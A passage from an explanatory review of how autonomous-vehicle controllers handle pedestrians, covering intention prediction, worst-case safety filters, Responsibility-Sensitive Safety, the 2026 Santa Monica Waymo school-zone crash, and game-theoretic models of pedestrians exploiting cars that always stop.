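| Participants who preferred it | 5 | 14 | 5 |

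When the pedestrian hung back, both controllers that used intention finished over 12 seconds sooner than the cautious one. When the pedestrian crossed late, the rule-based controller still saved almost 10 seconds, but the predictive one saved only 1. The predictive controller's times also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 17.6 seconds against 5.1 for the rule-based one, even though the paper describes removing outliers. Varga and colleagues attribute the very long runs to people who hesitated partway across, which made the car adjust its speed repeatedly. Because of this spread, the difference of almost 9 seconds between the two controllers was not statistically significant.

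The advantage of knowing the person's intention depends on how long the cautious controller waits, which its designers chose. If they had set the wait 5 seconds shorter, much of that advantage would have disappeared. The paper acknowledges that this setting affects both margins and delay.

The controllers that used intention left tighter margins, though the averages exaggerate the difference. The paper counts any car slower than 0.05 m/s as moving at that speed, so a car stopped 5 m away has a time-to-collision of 100 seconds. The cautious controller's 42 seconds therefore mostly reflect how long it stood still. Standing still also lowers the average deceleration needed, because a stopped car needs almost none. The paper doesn't report the closest approach in each run. Even so, the deceleration needed was a third to 60% higher with the controllers that used intention, and the difference was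 statistically significant in the hanging-back task.

Most participants preferred the faster controllers, but one who liked the cautious car reported feeling safest with it. Several couldn't tell the rule-based and predictive controllers apart, perhaps because Varga and colleagues tuned both the same way, adjusting the settings by trial and error until the behaviour seemed right. All these results are optimistic because of the joystick, since a real car has to infer intention from posture and movement and will sometimes get it wrong.

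### Better prediction or smaller margins?

A controller can also save time without better predictions, by braking later or stopping closer. *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) isolates this effect by raising the limit on the risk its planner accepts while keeping the same pedestrian model. Hitting a pedestrian counts as 8 units of risk. As the limit rises from 0.1 to 1 and then 5, the car stops closer to the crosswalk each time. At a limit of 10 it hits the pedestrian, presumably because the limit exceeds those 8 units. In *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019), which backs up a POMDP planner with automatic emergency braking, the choice of rewards had a similar effect. With some settings the car drove carefully and never needed the emergency brake, while with others it passed parked cars faster and needed it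 every time.

Better prediction should let a car brake less for pedestrians who wait, without braking later for those who cross. *VLM-VPI* (2026), which uses a model that handles both images and language to judge intention, tested this with 108 simulated pedestrians who gave way to the car. Its controller braked unnecessarily for 3 of them, and the baseline for about 8. These numbers are so small that the difference could be due to chance, but only better judgement of intention can produce this kind of gain.

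In Varga and colleagues' study, both controllers that used intention received the same joystick signal, so comparing them shows what forecasting the person's movement adds once the intention is known. Forecasting saved no measurable time, and it made the outcome less predictable in the late-crossing task. The time savings over the cautious controller came from a mixture of knowing the intention, waiting less and accepting tighter margins, and the study can't separate these effects. The four-mode controller's advantage over Thornton's planner came from waiting until the pedestrian moved rather than from forecasting intention.

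The clearest evidence that prediction helps comes from the study by Jayaraman and colleagues, in which the car kept a greater distance and still arrived sooner. That study also had the fastest cars, at 50 to 58 km/h, compared with 16 km/h in Kapania and colleagues' simulations and at most 30 km/h in those of Aryan and colleagues. This fits the braking distances, because waiting for a pedestrian's first step before braking has little drawback at low speeds but a large one at high speeds. But the simulated pedestrians decide when to cross in much the way the controller's forecast assumes, so the benefit with real people is probably smaller.

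## What does it cost to be safe against a pedestrian who is hidden or could do anything?

A controller that relies on prediction can fail when a pedestrian does something it considered unlikely, and it can't predict the movements of someone hidden behind a parked van. Worst-case methods consider everything a person could do before the car stops, however unlikely, and allow only speeds that are safe in all of those cases. How well they protect pedestrians and how much they delay the car depend on what the designer assumes people can do, especially how fast they can move.

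### Everywhere a person could be

A pedestrian's reachable set contains every place they could get to by a given time. For someone who can set off in any direction at any speed up to *w*, the set is a circle whose radius is *w* times the elapsed time. The car has to be able to stop before it touches the growing circle:

distance to the person ≥ stopping distance + how far the person could come towards the car while it stops

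Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h and a pedestrian is standing 2 m to the side of its path. With a half-second reaction and gentle braking at 2 m/s², the car needs 4.7 seconds and 21.5 m to stop. In 4.7 seconds, someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 6.5 m, which could put them in the lane and 6.2 m closer to the car. The car therefore has to start reacting 27.7 m away.

The same reasoning limits how fast the car can drive past. It must be able to stop before the person could cover the distance *y* to its path, which gives

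highest passing speed = *a* × (*y* ÷ *w* − *t*)

where *a* is the hardest braking available and *t* is the reaction time. The table uses 8 m/s² for emergency braking and for the passing speed.

| Assumed top speed of the person | Start of gentle braking | Start of emergency braking | Highest passing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s (walking) | 27.7 m | 9.3 m | 27 km/h |
| 2.8 m/s (jogging) | 34.4 m | 12.3 m | 6 km/h |
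| 5 m/s (running) | 44.8 m | 16.0 m | Cannot pass |

If the car has to hold the passing speed for 10 m, it loses about 0.2 seconds when the designer assumes the pedestrian might walk and about 7 seconds when the designer assumes they might jog. If the designer assumes they might run, the car waits until they move away.

*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) gives an example in which two approaching AVs cannot proceed because the reachable set of one person on a zebra crossing is too large. The paper builds smaller sets from recordings of people in the same behaviour mode, meaning a recognisable way of moving. These sets protect the person only while the person stays in that mode, and people at the kerb sometimes change their minds. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) similarly shrinks the sets of other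 vehicles by using an estimated range of accelerations instead of the full range.

In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020), the car follows a plan based on probabilities, but only while it still has a backup manoeuvre that is safe in the worst case. The car loses less time than it would by planning for the worst case throughout. The paper deals with other vehicles, though, and its worst case assumes that they obey traffic rules.

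### Overriding the planner

A safety filter sits between the planner and the brakes. It leaves a safe command unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe command. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive while the car is safe and reaches zero at the edge of danger. A simple choice is the distance left over after an emergency stop, where *d* is the distance to the obstacle and *b* is the hardest braking:

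*h* = *d* − *v*² ÷ 2*b*

The filter lets *h* shrink only in proportion to how much of it is left, so the car can approach the edge but not cross it:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*γ* × *h*

For this choice of *h* and a stationary obstacle, the condition caps the car's acceleration at *b* × (*γh* ÷ *v* − 1). With *b* = 8 m/s² and *γ* = 1 per second, a car at 30 km/h is effectively unrestricted 20 m from the obstacle. At 12.7 m it may no longer accelerate, at 10 m it must brake at 2.6 m/s² or harder, and at 4.3 m it must brake fully. Halving *γ* increases the distance at which the car may no longer accelerate from 12.7 m to 21 m, so it slows earlier and more gently but loses more time. A real filter must also allow for the delay before the brakes respond.

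Wang, Li and Sifakis (2020), in *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles*, use the related condition that the braking distance must never exceed the free distance ahead. Their controller speeds up when there is distance to spare, as long as the car can still stop. They prove that the car never hits anything if obstacles stand still or move in the same direction as the car, because then the free distance never shrinks faster than the car can brake.

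A person who steps into the lane breaks that assumption, because the free distance can fall from 50 m to 3 m in an instant. The barrier function has the same weakness, since at 30 km/h *h* would drop from about 46 m to below zero and braking could not restore it in time. The designer can prevent this by measuring the free distance to the edge of the person's reachable set instead of to the person. The filter then slows the car for people on the kerb, with the same delays as before.

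### A guarantee against reasonable behaviour

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, limits the delay by narrowing the guarantee. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) lists "reasonable assumptions" that a car may make about other road users. A car that follows the rules should never be to blame for a collision, although it may still be in one. The core rule is a minimum distance to whatever is ahead:

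safe distance = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*B*

The first two terms are the distance the car covers during its response time *ρ*, assuming it is still accelerating at *a*. The third is its braking distance at a moderate rate *b*. The last is the distance a vehicle ahead, moving at speed *u*, would cover while braking at its maximum rate *B*, which is zero for a stationary object. With *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s² and *b* = 4 m/s², a car at 30 km/h must stay at least 15.3 m from a stationary obstacle.

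For hidden road users, RSS measures from the "exposure time", the first moment when nothing blocks the car's view of them. If a hidden vehicle then emerges faster than a set limit, the situation counts as unreasonable under RSS and the car that hits it is not to blame. The rule for hidden pedestrians is stricter. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) explains that the car's average speed from when the person becomes visible until the collision must be lower than the person's, so the car must travel a shorter distance than the person in that time.

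If someone appears right in front of the car, the car has no time to brake, so it can meet this rule only if it is already moving more slowly than they are. The paper concludes that RSS may require speeds below 10 km/h near hidden areas before anyone appears. Yet RSS also rejects slowing for a person who might emerge from any hidden space as "too defensive". The paper also objects more broadly that RSS aims to exclude responsibility, not to show that the remaining risk is reasonable. A car could follow every RSS rule and still hit people whose behaviour falls outside its assumptions.

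Although RSS gives only this narrower guarantee, Wang and colleagues cite a study in which simply applying its distances still left undesirable gaps between vehicles and made traffic less efficient.

### The speed limit beside a parked van

Suppose someone steps into the car's path from behind a parked van when the car is a distance *s* away. The car can stop in time if its stopping distance is no longer than *s*. Setting *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ 2*a* equal to *s* and solving for the speed gives

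highest safe speed = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*as*) − *at*

With a half-second reaction and emergency braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop within a sight distance of 5 m from at most 21 km/h, and within 10 m from at most 33 km/h. If it is to stop gently, at 2 m/s², the limits are 13 and 19 km/h.

The sight distance depends on how fast the person moves and how close the car passes to the van. A person becomes visible as they clear the side of the van and reaches the car's path *y* ÷ *w* seconds later, where *y* is the gap between the van and that path and *w* is the person's speed. If the gap is 1.5 m, a child running at 2.8 m/s crosses it in 0.54 seconds. A car at 30 km/h travels 4.5 m in that time but needs 8.5 m for an emergency stop. An adult walking at 1.4 m/s takes twice as long, which gives the car 8.9 m, just enough to stop.

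Replacing *s* with the distance the car travels in that time gives a simpler limit:

highest safe speed = 2*a* × (*y* ÷ *w* − *t*)

For the running child this speed is 2 km/h. If the car moves over by a metre, widening the gap to 2.5 m, the speed rises to 23 km/h. Where there is room, steering away from parked vehicles therefore delays the car much less than slowing down. A child who emerges later than the formula assumes would run into the side of the car.

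*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a rule for passing a parked vehicle that could hide a pedestrian, which it uses to teach a driving system by example. The car slows at 2 m/s² to 4 m/s (14 km/h) before its front bumper reaches the parked vehicle. It holds that speed until it has passed the place where someone could emerge, then accelerates at 1.5 m/s². If a pedestrian appears, the car reacts after half a second and brakes at up to 8 m/s², so it can stop within 3 m from 4 m/s. The paper's simulated pedestrians move at 1.27 to 2.8 m/s, and a fifth of them are children.

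With these settings, a car that was driving at 30 km/h loses 0.6 seconds braking, 0.8 seconds covering 6 m at the lower speed and 0.8 seconds accelerating again, or about 2.1 seconds in all. At the official US value of time, that delay is worth about one cent per rider. On a street with 100 m of parked vehicles, the same rule adds about 14 seconds, and many city trips would include several such stretches. The rule is much easier to justify if the controller applies it only where a hidden person is likely, such as outside a school when children are arriving.

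### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

At about 8:30 on a clear, dry Friday morning, a Waymo car with nobody aboard was driving north on 24th Street in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB, it had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned left at a stop sign. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane, at the intersection the Waymo had just left. A nine-year-old got out of the last one's right rear door, went to its front and quickly crossed the road between it and a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked, hit the child near its front-right headlight and stopped almost immediately.

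The child fell, walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance. A Waymo remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes a busier scene than the NTSB does, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Police said the child crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle*.

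Waymo puts the impact speed at under 6 mph. If the car braked at 8 m/s², it took 3.2 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph. A car that began braking at the same spot could have stopped within that distance from at most 15.9 mph, which is √(17² − 6²) and holds for any constant braking rate. If the brakes took half a second to respond, the maximum rises to 16.3 mph, because a slower car would have travelled less far before braking. A car travelling at 15 mph, the limit in the zone the Waymo car had just left, would have stopped roughly half a metre short of the child.

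At 17 mph, a car takes 13.2 seconds to cover 100 m. Driving at 16 mph adds 0.8 seconds, and 15 mph adds 1.8. These figures rely on hindsight, since the controller couldn't know where a child would appear. If this child had appeared a metre closer, the car would have had to be going no faster than 13 to 15 mph.

The child had also nearly got across. She came from the car's left and it hit her with its right-hand corner, so a car arriving a few tenths of a second later would probably have missed her. Slowing down earlier gives a pedestrian more time to get clear, even when the car can't stop in time.

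Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably exceeding the 15 mph limit moments before the crash. That is possible, but the published facts don't establish it. The car traveled roughly 5 to 9 m between leaving the 15 mph zone and starting to brake, and it could have sped up from 15 to 17 mph in that distance with a gentle acceleration of about 0.7 to 1.2 m/s².

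### Was 17 mph careful enough?

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) presents the crash as a success for the company's software. Waymo says that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model. The model, NIEON, represents a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. Most drivers fall short of that, so it is a demanding benchmark for reactions. The Robot Report says that in a 2022 comparison based on reconstructed fatal crashes in Arizona, NIEON prevented 62% of the collisions and Waymo's software prevented 75%.

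The 14 mph figure is plausible. A car braking at 8 m/s² takes 1.2 m to slow from 17 to 14 mph, so the modelled human would have started braking 2 m, or about a quarter of a second, later than the Waymo did. The formula that Ramesh and colleagues use gives about a 20% chance of serious injury at 14 mph and 8% at 6 mph, although it overstates the harm of gentle impacts. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies AVs, told KQED that Waymo cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, while many human drivers don't, and that a faster car would have hit the child harder.

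The comparison has a large gap, however, because it assumes the human approaches at the same 17 mph as the car and compares only their reactions. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful driver would have adjusted their driving before the child came into view. He considers a child appearing between vehicles ordinary at school drop-off, and thinks Waymo should arguably have avoided school areas altogether. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, calls on Waymo to release the video, which could show what the child was doing before she emerged.

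Koopman has the stronger argument about the approach speed. The reaction model can't show that 17 mph was reasonable, because it takes that speed as given. Driving 1 or 2 mph slower would probably have prevented this collision and added only a second or two per 100 m, and the car had no riders to delay. The car's driving would probably also have failed the RSS rule for hidden pedestrians, because it averaged about 11.5 mph (5.1 m/s) while braking from 17 to 6 mph, which is faster than a nine-year-old is likely to cover the first few metres from between parked cars. But one crash can't show how often driving slower would prevent collisions elsewhere, and any assessment of a rule for all school streets would have to include the delay on every trip where no child appears.

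Waymo now has a model that could address Koopman's objection. Its Reference Driver (ReD), announced in June (Waymo, 2026), simulates how a careful driver updates beliefs about other road users and chooses between braking and swerving. Unlike many models of last-second reactions, it can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. ReD is based on *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2026), a paper from Waymo and Delft University of Technology. Four of its seven authors work at Waymo. The 2025 preprint, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, tested the model in three very different scenarios.

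Running ReD on the Santa Monica street would estimate how fast a careful driver would have approached the queue. Waymo's announcement doesn't mention the crash. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers could try this, though they would need to know what the car's sensors detected. The result would also depend on the probability the model assigns to a child emerging, and there is no agreed figure for that.

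NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 Waymo vehicles. The agency is investigating whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the children nearby. It will also examine how the software is meant to behave around schools, including whether it keeps to speed limits. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the crash as under investigation in April 2026. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December.

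## What happens when pedestrians learn that the car will always stop?

A controller that allows for everything a person could do may find no safe way to move, which researchers call the freezing robot problem. Pedestrians who know that a car will always stop for them have less reason to wait, which can make the problem worse.

### When every way forward looks unsafe

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the problem in 2010 for robots moving through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, they wrote, "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe", and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. This happens when the planner predicts each person's path as if the robot weren't there, then avoids every predicted path. According to *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020), the robot freezes when the people just in front of it stand less than twice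 its minimum clearance apart. With a clearance of 1 m, it can't pass between people standing 1.8 m apart, although a human would.

According to Sathyamoorthy's team, the earliest papers on robots freezing near people showed that even a robot that predicts people's paths perfectly gets stuck unless it also models their willingness to make room. The team's method steers the robot away early from places where it could freeze, and it cut freezing by more than 80% in difficult indoor tests. A car in a lane has little room to steer, so it mostly has to solve the problem by adjusting its speed.

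Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, argue that the 2010 definition covers only the extreme case. They cite one experiment in which a robot performed three times worse at densities of 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not literally freeze until 0.55. The lower figure is only one person per 5 m². At such densities a robot may creep forward or push in too fast.

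Sun and colleagues give the example of a robot and a person meeting at a doorway wide enough for both to pass at once. The robot measures how much space the person takes up in the open and assumes that this stays the same at the door. It calculates that only one of them can fit, so it dodges or rushes, when the person would have moved over. Sun and colleagues propose forecasting how willing each side is to give way at every moment, but they show this only in a small simulation of the doorway.

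The same mistake can happen at a kerb. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, the car braked for a pedestrian who was slowing down to wait, which gave the pedestrian a gap to cross.

### Claiming priority

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to analyze how pedestrians would respond to cars that always stop. It models a crossing as the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. The car and the pedestrian can each go or yield. The payoffs below are invented and given in seconds, with the car's first and the pedestrian's second. A side that waits for the other loses 4 seconds. If both hold back, one of them eventually goes first at random, so each loses 2 seconds on average. A collision counts as losing 1,000 seconds for each.

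| | Pedestrian yields | Pedestrian goes |
|---|---|---|
| Car yields | −2, −2 | −4, 0 |
| Car goes | 0, −4 | −1,000, −1,000 |

The game has two stable outcomes (Nash equilibria) in which neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. In one, the car goes and the pedestrian yields, and in the other, the pedestrian goes and the car yields. In a third equilibrium, each side goes with a small probability *q* that leaves the other indifferent between going and yielding. The expected loss is 1,000*q* from going and 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from yielding. These are equal when *q* is about 0.2%, so both go at once in about 4 encounters per million.

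Now suppose that the car always yields and the pedestrian knows it. The bottom row no longer applies, and the pedestrian loses 2 seconds by yielding and nothing by going, so going is always better. Economists often illustrate the power of commitment with the game of Chicken. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, describes a driver who removes the steering wheel, which forces the other driver to swerve as long as the other driver can see it. An AV that always stops has instead committed to yielding.

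UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* describes a model by Millard-Ball in which pedestrians yield to human drivers but cross in front of self-driving cars, because they know these cars won't be drunk or distracted and will obey the law. Millard-Ball expected this behaviour to favour neighbourhoods built around walking, but also to delay the adoption of self-driving cars, because they would be slow in city traffic.

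The cost could grow quickly at busy crossings. Suppose people step out at random, *r* per second on average, each takes *t* seconds to clear the car's path, and none of them ever waits for a car. A car that arrives just as someone steps out then waits on average

average wait = (e^(*r* × *t*) − 1) ÷ *r*

The car can get stuck even if no pedestrian is malicious. With *t* = 4 seconds, the wait is about 7 seconds if one person steps out every 4 seconds, 13 seconds if one steps out every 2 seconds, and 54 seconds if one steps out every second.

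The argument depends on two conditions. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* notes that pedestrians can cross "with impunity" only if they are visible from far enough away for the car to stop. A car doing 30 km/h cannot stop for someone who steps out less than 8.5 m ahead. Pedestrians also have to know which cars are automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that this will be hard while AVs are still few, and the uncertainty may make people wait. Recognizing them gets easier when the cars carry conspicuous sensors and have nobody at the wheel.

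### Chicken in small steps

In the basic game each side decides once, but a real approach lasts several seconds and each side can watch the other. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) therefore proposes Sequential Chicken, which splits the approach into turns. The car is *y* boxes from the conflict point and the pedestrian *x* boxes. On each turn, both simultaneously choose SLOW (one box) or FAST (two boxes). If both end a turn in the last two boxes, numbered 0 and 1, they collide. Neither can swerve or stop completely, and they can signal only by moving.

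The choices lead to a new pair of positions, which is another game of the same kind. The value of a position is the loss each player can expect when both play as well as possible from there:

value(*y*, *x*) = solution of the 2 × 2 game between value(*y* − 1, *x* − 1), value(*y* − 1, *x* − 2), value(*y* − 2, *x* − 1) and value(*y* − 2, *x* − 2)

Every turn brings both players closer, so the calculation can start from the end and work backwards. Two turns are enough to show the method. Suppose each turn lasts one second, so that going SLOW once loses half a second, and that a collision counts as a 3-second loss.

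Both players start three boxes away. If both go FAST, they reach box 1 together and collide. If both go SLOW, they reach box 2, where every possible move ends in a collision on the next turn. If only one goes SLOW, the other gets through first.

| Three boxes away | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Car SLOW | −3.5, −3.5 | −0.5, 0 |
| Car FAST | 0, −0.5 | −3, −3 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other player goes SLOW. On average, a player who goes FAST loses 3(1 − *p*) seconds, and one who goes SLOW loses 3.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) seconds. The two losses are equal when *p* = 5/12, or about 42%, and each player then loses 1.75 seconds on average.

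One turn earlier, the players are five boxes away. If both go FAST, they arrive at three boxes, where each expects to lose 1.75 seconds. If both go SLOW, they arrive at four boxes, where the same method gives an expected loss of 1.59 seconds, or 2.09 with the half second already lost. If only one goes SLOW, that player loses half a second and the conflict is over. If each player goes SLOW with probability *p*, the expected loss is 1.75(1 − *p*) for going FAST and 2.09*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) for going SLOW. The two are equal when *p* = 37%.

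Repeating this gives a 26% chance of yielding at seven boxes and 17% at nine, so both players become more willing to yield as they get closer. (The even-numbered boxes give a bumpier series, because a player who yields there has to go SLOW twice.) Two players who start five boxes from the conflict point and follow this strategy collide in about a quarter of games. The rate is this high because the penalty for a collision is so small here. Starting farther away gives them more chances to settle who yields, but Fox's team proved that the probability of a collision never reaches zero when positions are the only signal. If it were zero, one player could go FAST every time at no risk.

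### What people do in the game

The model doesn't specify how many seconds people would give up to avoid a collision, so researchers estimate it from how people play the game. Early estimates were implausibly low, evidently because people were playing to win. In *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) had 16 people play it as a board game. The players cared more about time than about collisions, and they collided more often when the winner got an extra chocolate. In *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction* by Camara, Cosar and colleagues, nine pairs of people walked the game on a floor grid and would give up only two-thirds of a turn to avoid a collision.

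Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), in *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle*, found the reverse in virtual reality. They asked 11 people to cross as they would in everyday life while a car played Sequential Chicken at 15 to 30 km/h. The participants crossed first in only 6 of 55 encounters, usually after a few trials had familiarized them with the car. The estimated penalty for a collision was too large to distinguish from infinity with these data. In another experiment, with a small vehicle that slowed to 4 km/h when it yielded, people crossed first in 34% of encounters. They seem to have responded to how the vehicle moved, as nobody had told them that it was automated.

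Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, ran the first test with a real vehicle, a small self-driving one that carries one passenger. The vehicle forecast the pedestrian's path as a straight line and checked whether it and the pedestrian would reach the crossing point at nearly the same time. If so, it played chicken, choosing between full and half speed every half second. It never steered around anyone. Its software treated a collision as equivalent to losing 100 seconds.

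Each of 27 people made 20 crossings in front of the vehicle, producing 572 conflicts. Pedestrians eventually won 57% of these and the vehicle won 43%. Pedestrians slowed immediately in 26% of the conflicts. If the car did not yield, the chance that a pedestrian would already have yielded rose from about zero at 4 m to almost one near the crossing point. The model matched this curve closely, and it fit best when it treated a collision as equivalent to losing 3 seconds.

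Three seconds can't be the value people place on avoiding being hit by a car. At the official US values, a collision at 30 km/h is equivalent to about 76 million seconds of one rider's time. The experiment was very unlike a street. The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 m/s, and participants had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to about 0.4 m/s. A safety operator on board could cut the motors at any time, in which case the "collision" was only a failed crossing. The model also applies the penalty whenever the vehicle and the pedestrian are both in the last two boxes, which cover about 40 cm of the pedestrian's path. Soni and Fox suggest that the 3 seconds may partly measure the discomfort of being so close to the vehicle.

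The 57% figure is weak evidence of how assertive people are. After each crossing, the operator moved the vehicle's starting point closer if the pedestrian had won and farther away if the pedestrian had lost, to create more conflicts. This pushes the result towards an even split. The model also fits less well within the last metre, where it predicts that people yield about half the time, but nearly all of them did.

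A more serious gap is that the study had no vehicle that always stopped. Its results show that people's yielding follows the shape the model predicts, but not whether a vehicle playing Chicken gets through sooner than one that gives way to everyone, or whether the second kind would freeze. The best evidence of how people treat a vehicle they expect to stop was an unplanned result of the design. The operator made three emergency stops, and all three participants said afterwards that they had deliberately been testing the operator and would not have been so aggressive without the safety stop. Three stops in 540 crossings is few, but this is the behaviour that Millard-Ball predicted.

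### Do people exploit real automated vehicles?

The most cited field evidence comes from driverless shuttles that ran in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, between 2014 and 2016. In *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues classified 516 encounters from about 23 hours of video. The shuttles drove at 7 to 14 km/h and had no steering wheel, so people could easily tell they were automated.

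Only 5 of the 516 encounters involved someone testing the shuttle. A teenage girl stuck out a leg as it approached, two men separately jumped out to see if it would stop, two boys ran back and forth in front of it, and one man seemed to be communicating with the onboard operator. By contrast, in 37 encounters people stopped to let the shuttle pass, sometimes at a zebra crossing where they had priority. Madigan and colleagues conclude that people mostly kept to their usual habits around traffic.

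Later papers have overstated this evidence. Camara, Dickinson and Fox write in their virtual-reality paper that people learned to step out on purpose about once every three hours. In the video study, people tested the shuttle this way once every 4.8 hours. The study's figure of roughly one every three hours is for near misses. There were 14 of these, and most involved people who crossed close in front of the shuttle, failed to notice it or were slow to move. One involved a man who jumped out suddenly.

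There are also reasons to think that the 1% understates the problem. Madigan's team point out that many of the people in the videos had probably met a shuttle only once or twice, so they had little chance to learn that it would always stop. However, the shuttles had been running for about four months when they were recorded, so local regulars could have learned this. Pedestrians also had little to gain by pushing in, because a shuttle at 10 km/h delays them very little.

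Surveys suggest that people would be bolder with AVs than with human drivers. Among the studies that Ye and colleagues list, an Australian survey of 493 people found a significantly higher intention to cross in front of AVs in risky situations, and less fear of doing so. A survey of 589 people in China found that those who trusted AVs more were more willing to cross. But what people say in a questionnaire about a hypothetical car may be quite different from what they do on a street.

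Some riders say that other drivers take advantage of cautious robotaxis. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one participant said that the car "doesn't dare to compete for lanes" and that it drives very slowly after other cars cut in front of it. Another recalled a robotaxi that stood still for over half an hour while letting others go. These are a few riders' recollections and concern drivers more than pedestrians, but drivers also learn which vehicles will give way.

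If pedestrians exploited the car's caution in 1 encounter in 100, and each time forced a full stop that delayed it by 4.2 seconds, the average delay would be 0.04 seconds per encounter. A controller that slows to 20 km/h for everyone at the kerb loses half a second each time, about twelve times as much. On present evidence, a cautious car therefore loses far more time by slowing for everyone than by stopping for people who take advantage of it. That would change if exploitation became common, but nobody has tested whether it does when local people meet AVs every day.

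### Should a car ever threaten a person?

In the Sequential Chicken model, a car that can only yield or keep going makes progress against determined pedestrians only by having a small chance of hitting them. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, call this undesirable and unethical. A programmer who deliberately set such a chance would be planning the collision in advance, which the law generally treats far more seriously than an accident. The threat of collision also works only on people who see the car and understand what it is doing, so a small child or a blind person would bear the risk without being able to respond to it.

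The main proposed answer is that the car can deter pedestrians without hitting them, because any penalty will work if it comes often enough. Camara and Fox consider horns, jets of water and public shaming on video screens, but they favour making people uncomfortable by entering their personal space, which the anthropologist Edward Hall put at up to 1.2 m from the body. In the equations, this frequent small discomfort replaces the rare collision.

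Deterring pedestrians by coming uncomfortably close could work for a delivery robot but not for a car at ordinary speed. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² can go no faster than 7 km/h if it is to come within 1.2 m of someone in its path and still be able to stop. Even at 3.6 m, the outer edge of what Hall called the social zone, the limit is 16 km/h. A car doing 30 km/h that gets that close can no longer stop, so it threatens the pedestrian with a collision, not just discomfort. At low speeds, the discomfort would also affect some people more than others. In La Rochelle, older people were already more likely than others to stop for the shuttle, and a pushier vehicle would probably gain the most from them.

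Camara and Fox also doubt whether a company may deliberately inflict even small harms on the public. The closest precedent they find is the 2014 controversy over a Facebook experiment that made some users sad without their consent.

Another reply is that a car can use its speed as a signal. Holding its speed shows a waiting person that the car plans to go first, and at 30 km/h it can do this until it is 21.5 m away and still stop gently. The car will still brake if the person steps out. Most crossings already work this way, and few people crossed ahead of the car in virtual reality, which suggests that the signal is effective. But it only settles who goes first when both sides are willing to take turns, and someone who knows that the car will stop can ignore it. A car can also end a standoff in which each waits for the other by letting its estimate of a hesitating person's intention to cross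 fade and then moving off slowly. This has the same limit, because a person who stays in front of the car can still hold it there.

The law can deal with those people without the car having to threaten them. California's ban on stepping suddenly into the path of a close car already covers some of them, and an AV's cameras would record anyone who broke it. But enforcement has drawbacks too. Camara and Fox mention reports that the Chinese city of Shenzhen has tried using face recognition to fine jaywalkers, and many people would find that worse than a slow taxi. It would be far out of proportion to the rate of exploitation seen in La Rochelle and Trikala.

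At a marked crossing, where pedestrians often have priority, someone who steps out in front of a car that will stop may be using that priority rather than exploiting the car. Madigan's team cite a 1998 Swedish study in which drivers gave way at zebra crossings in only 5% of cases where a pedestrian was present. Much of the power that Millard-Ball expects pedestrians to gain would be priority that the law already gives them but human drivers have withheld. A car that threatened people at these crossings to save time would be breaking the rule, and lawmakers accepted the delay from giving way when they wrote it.

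## How do simulated pedestrians differ from real ones?

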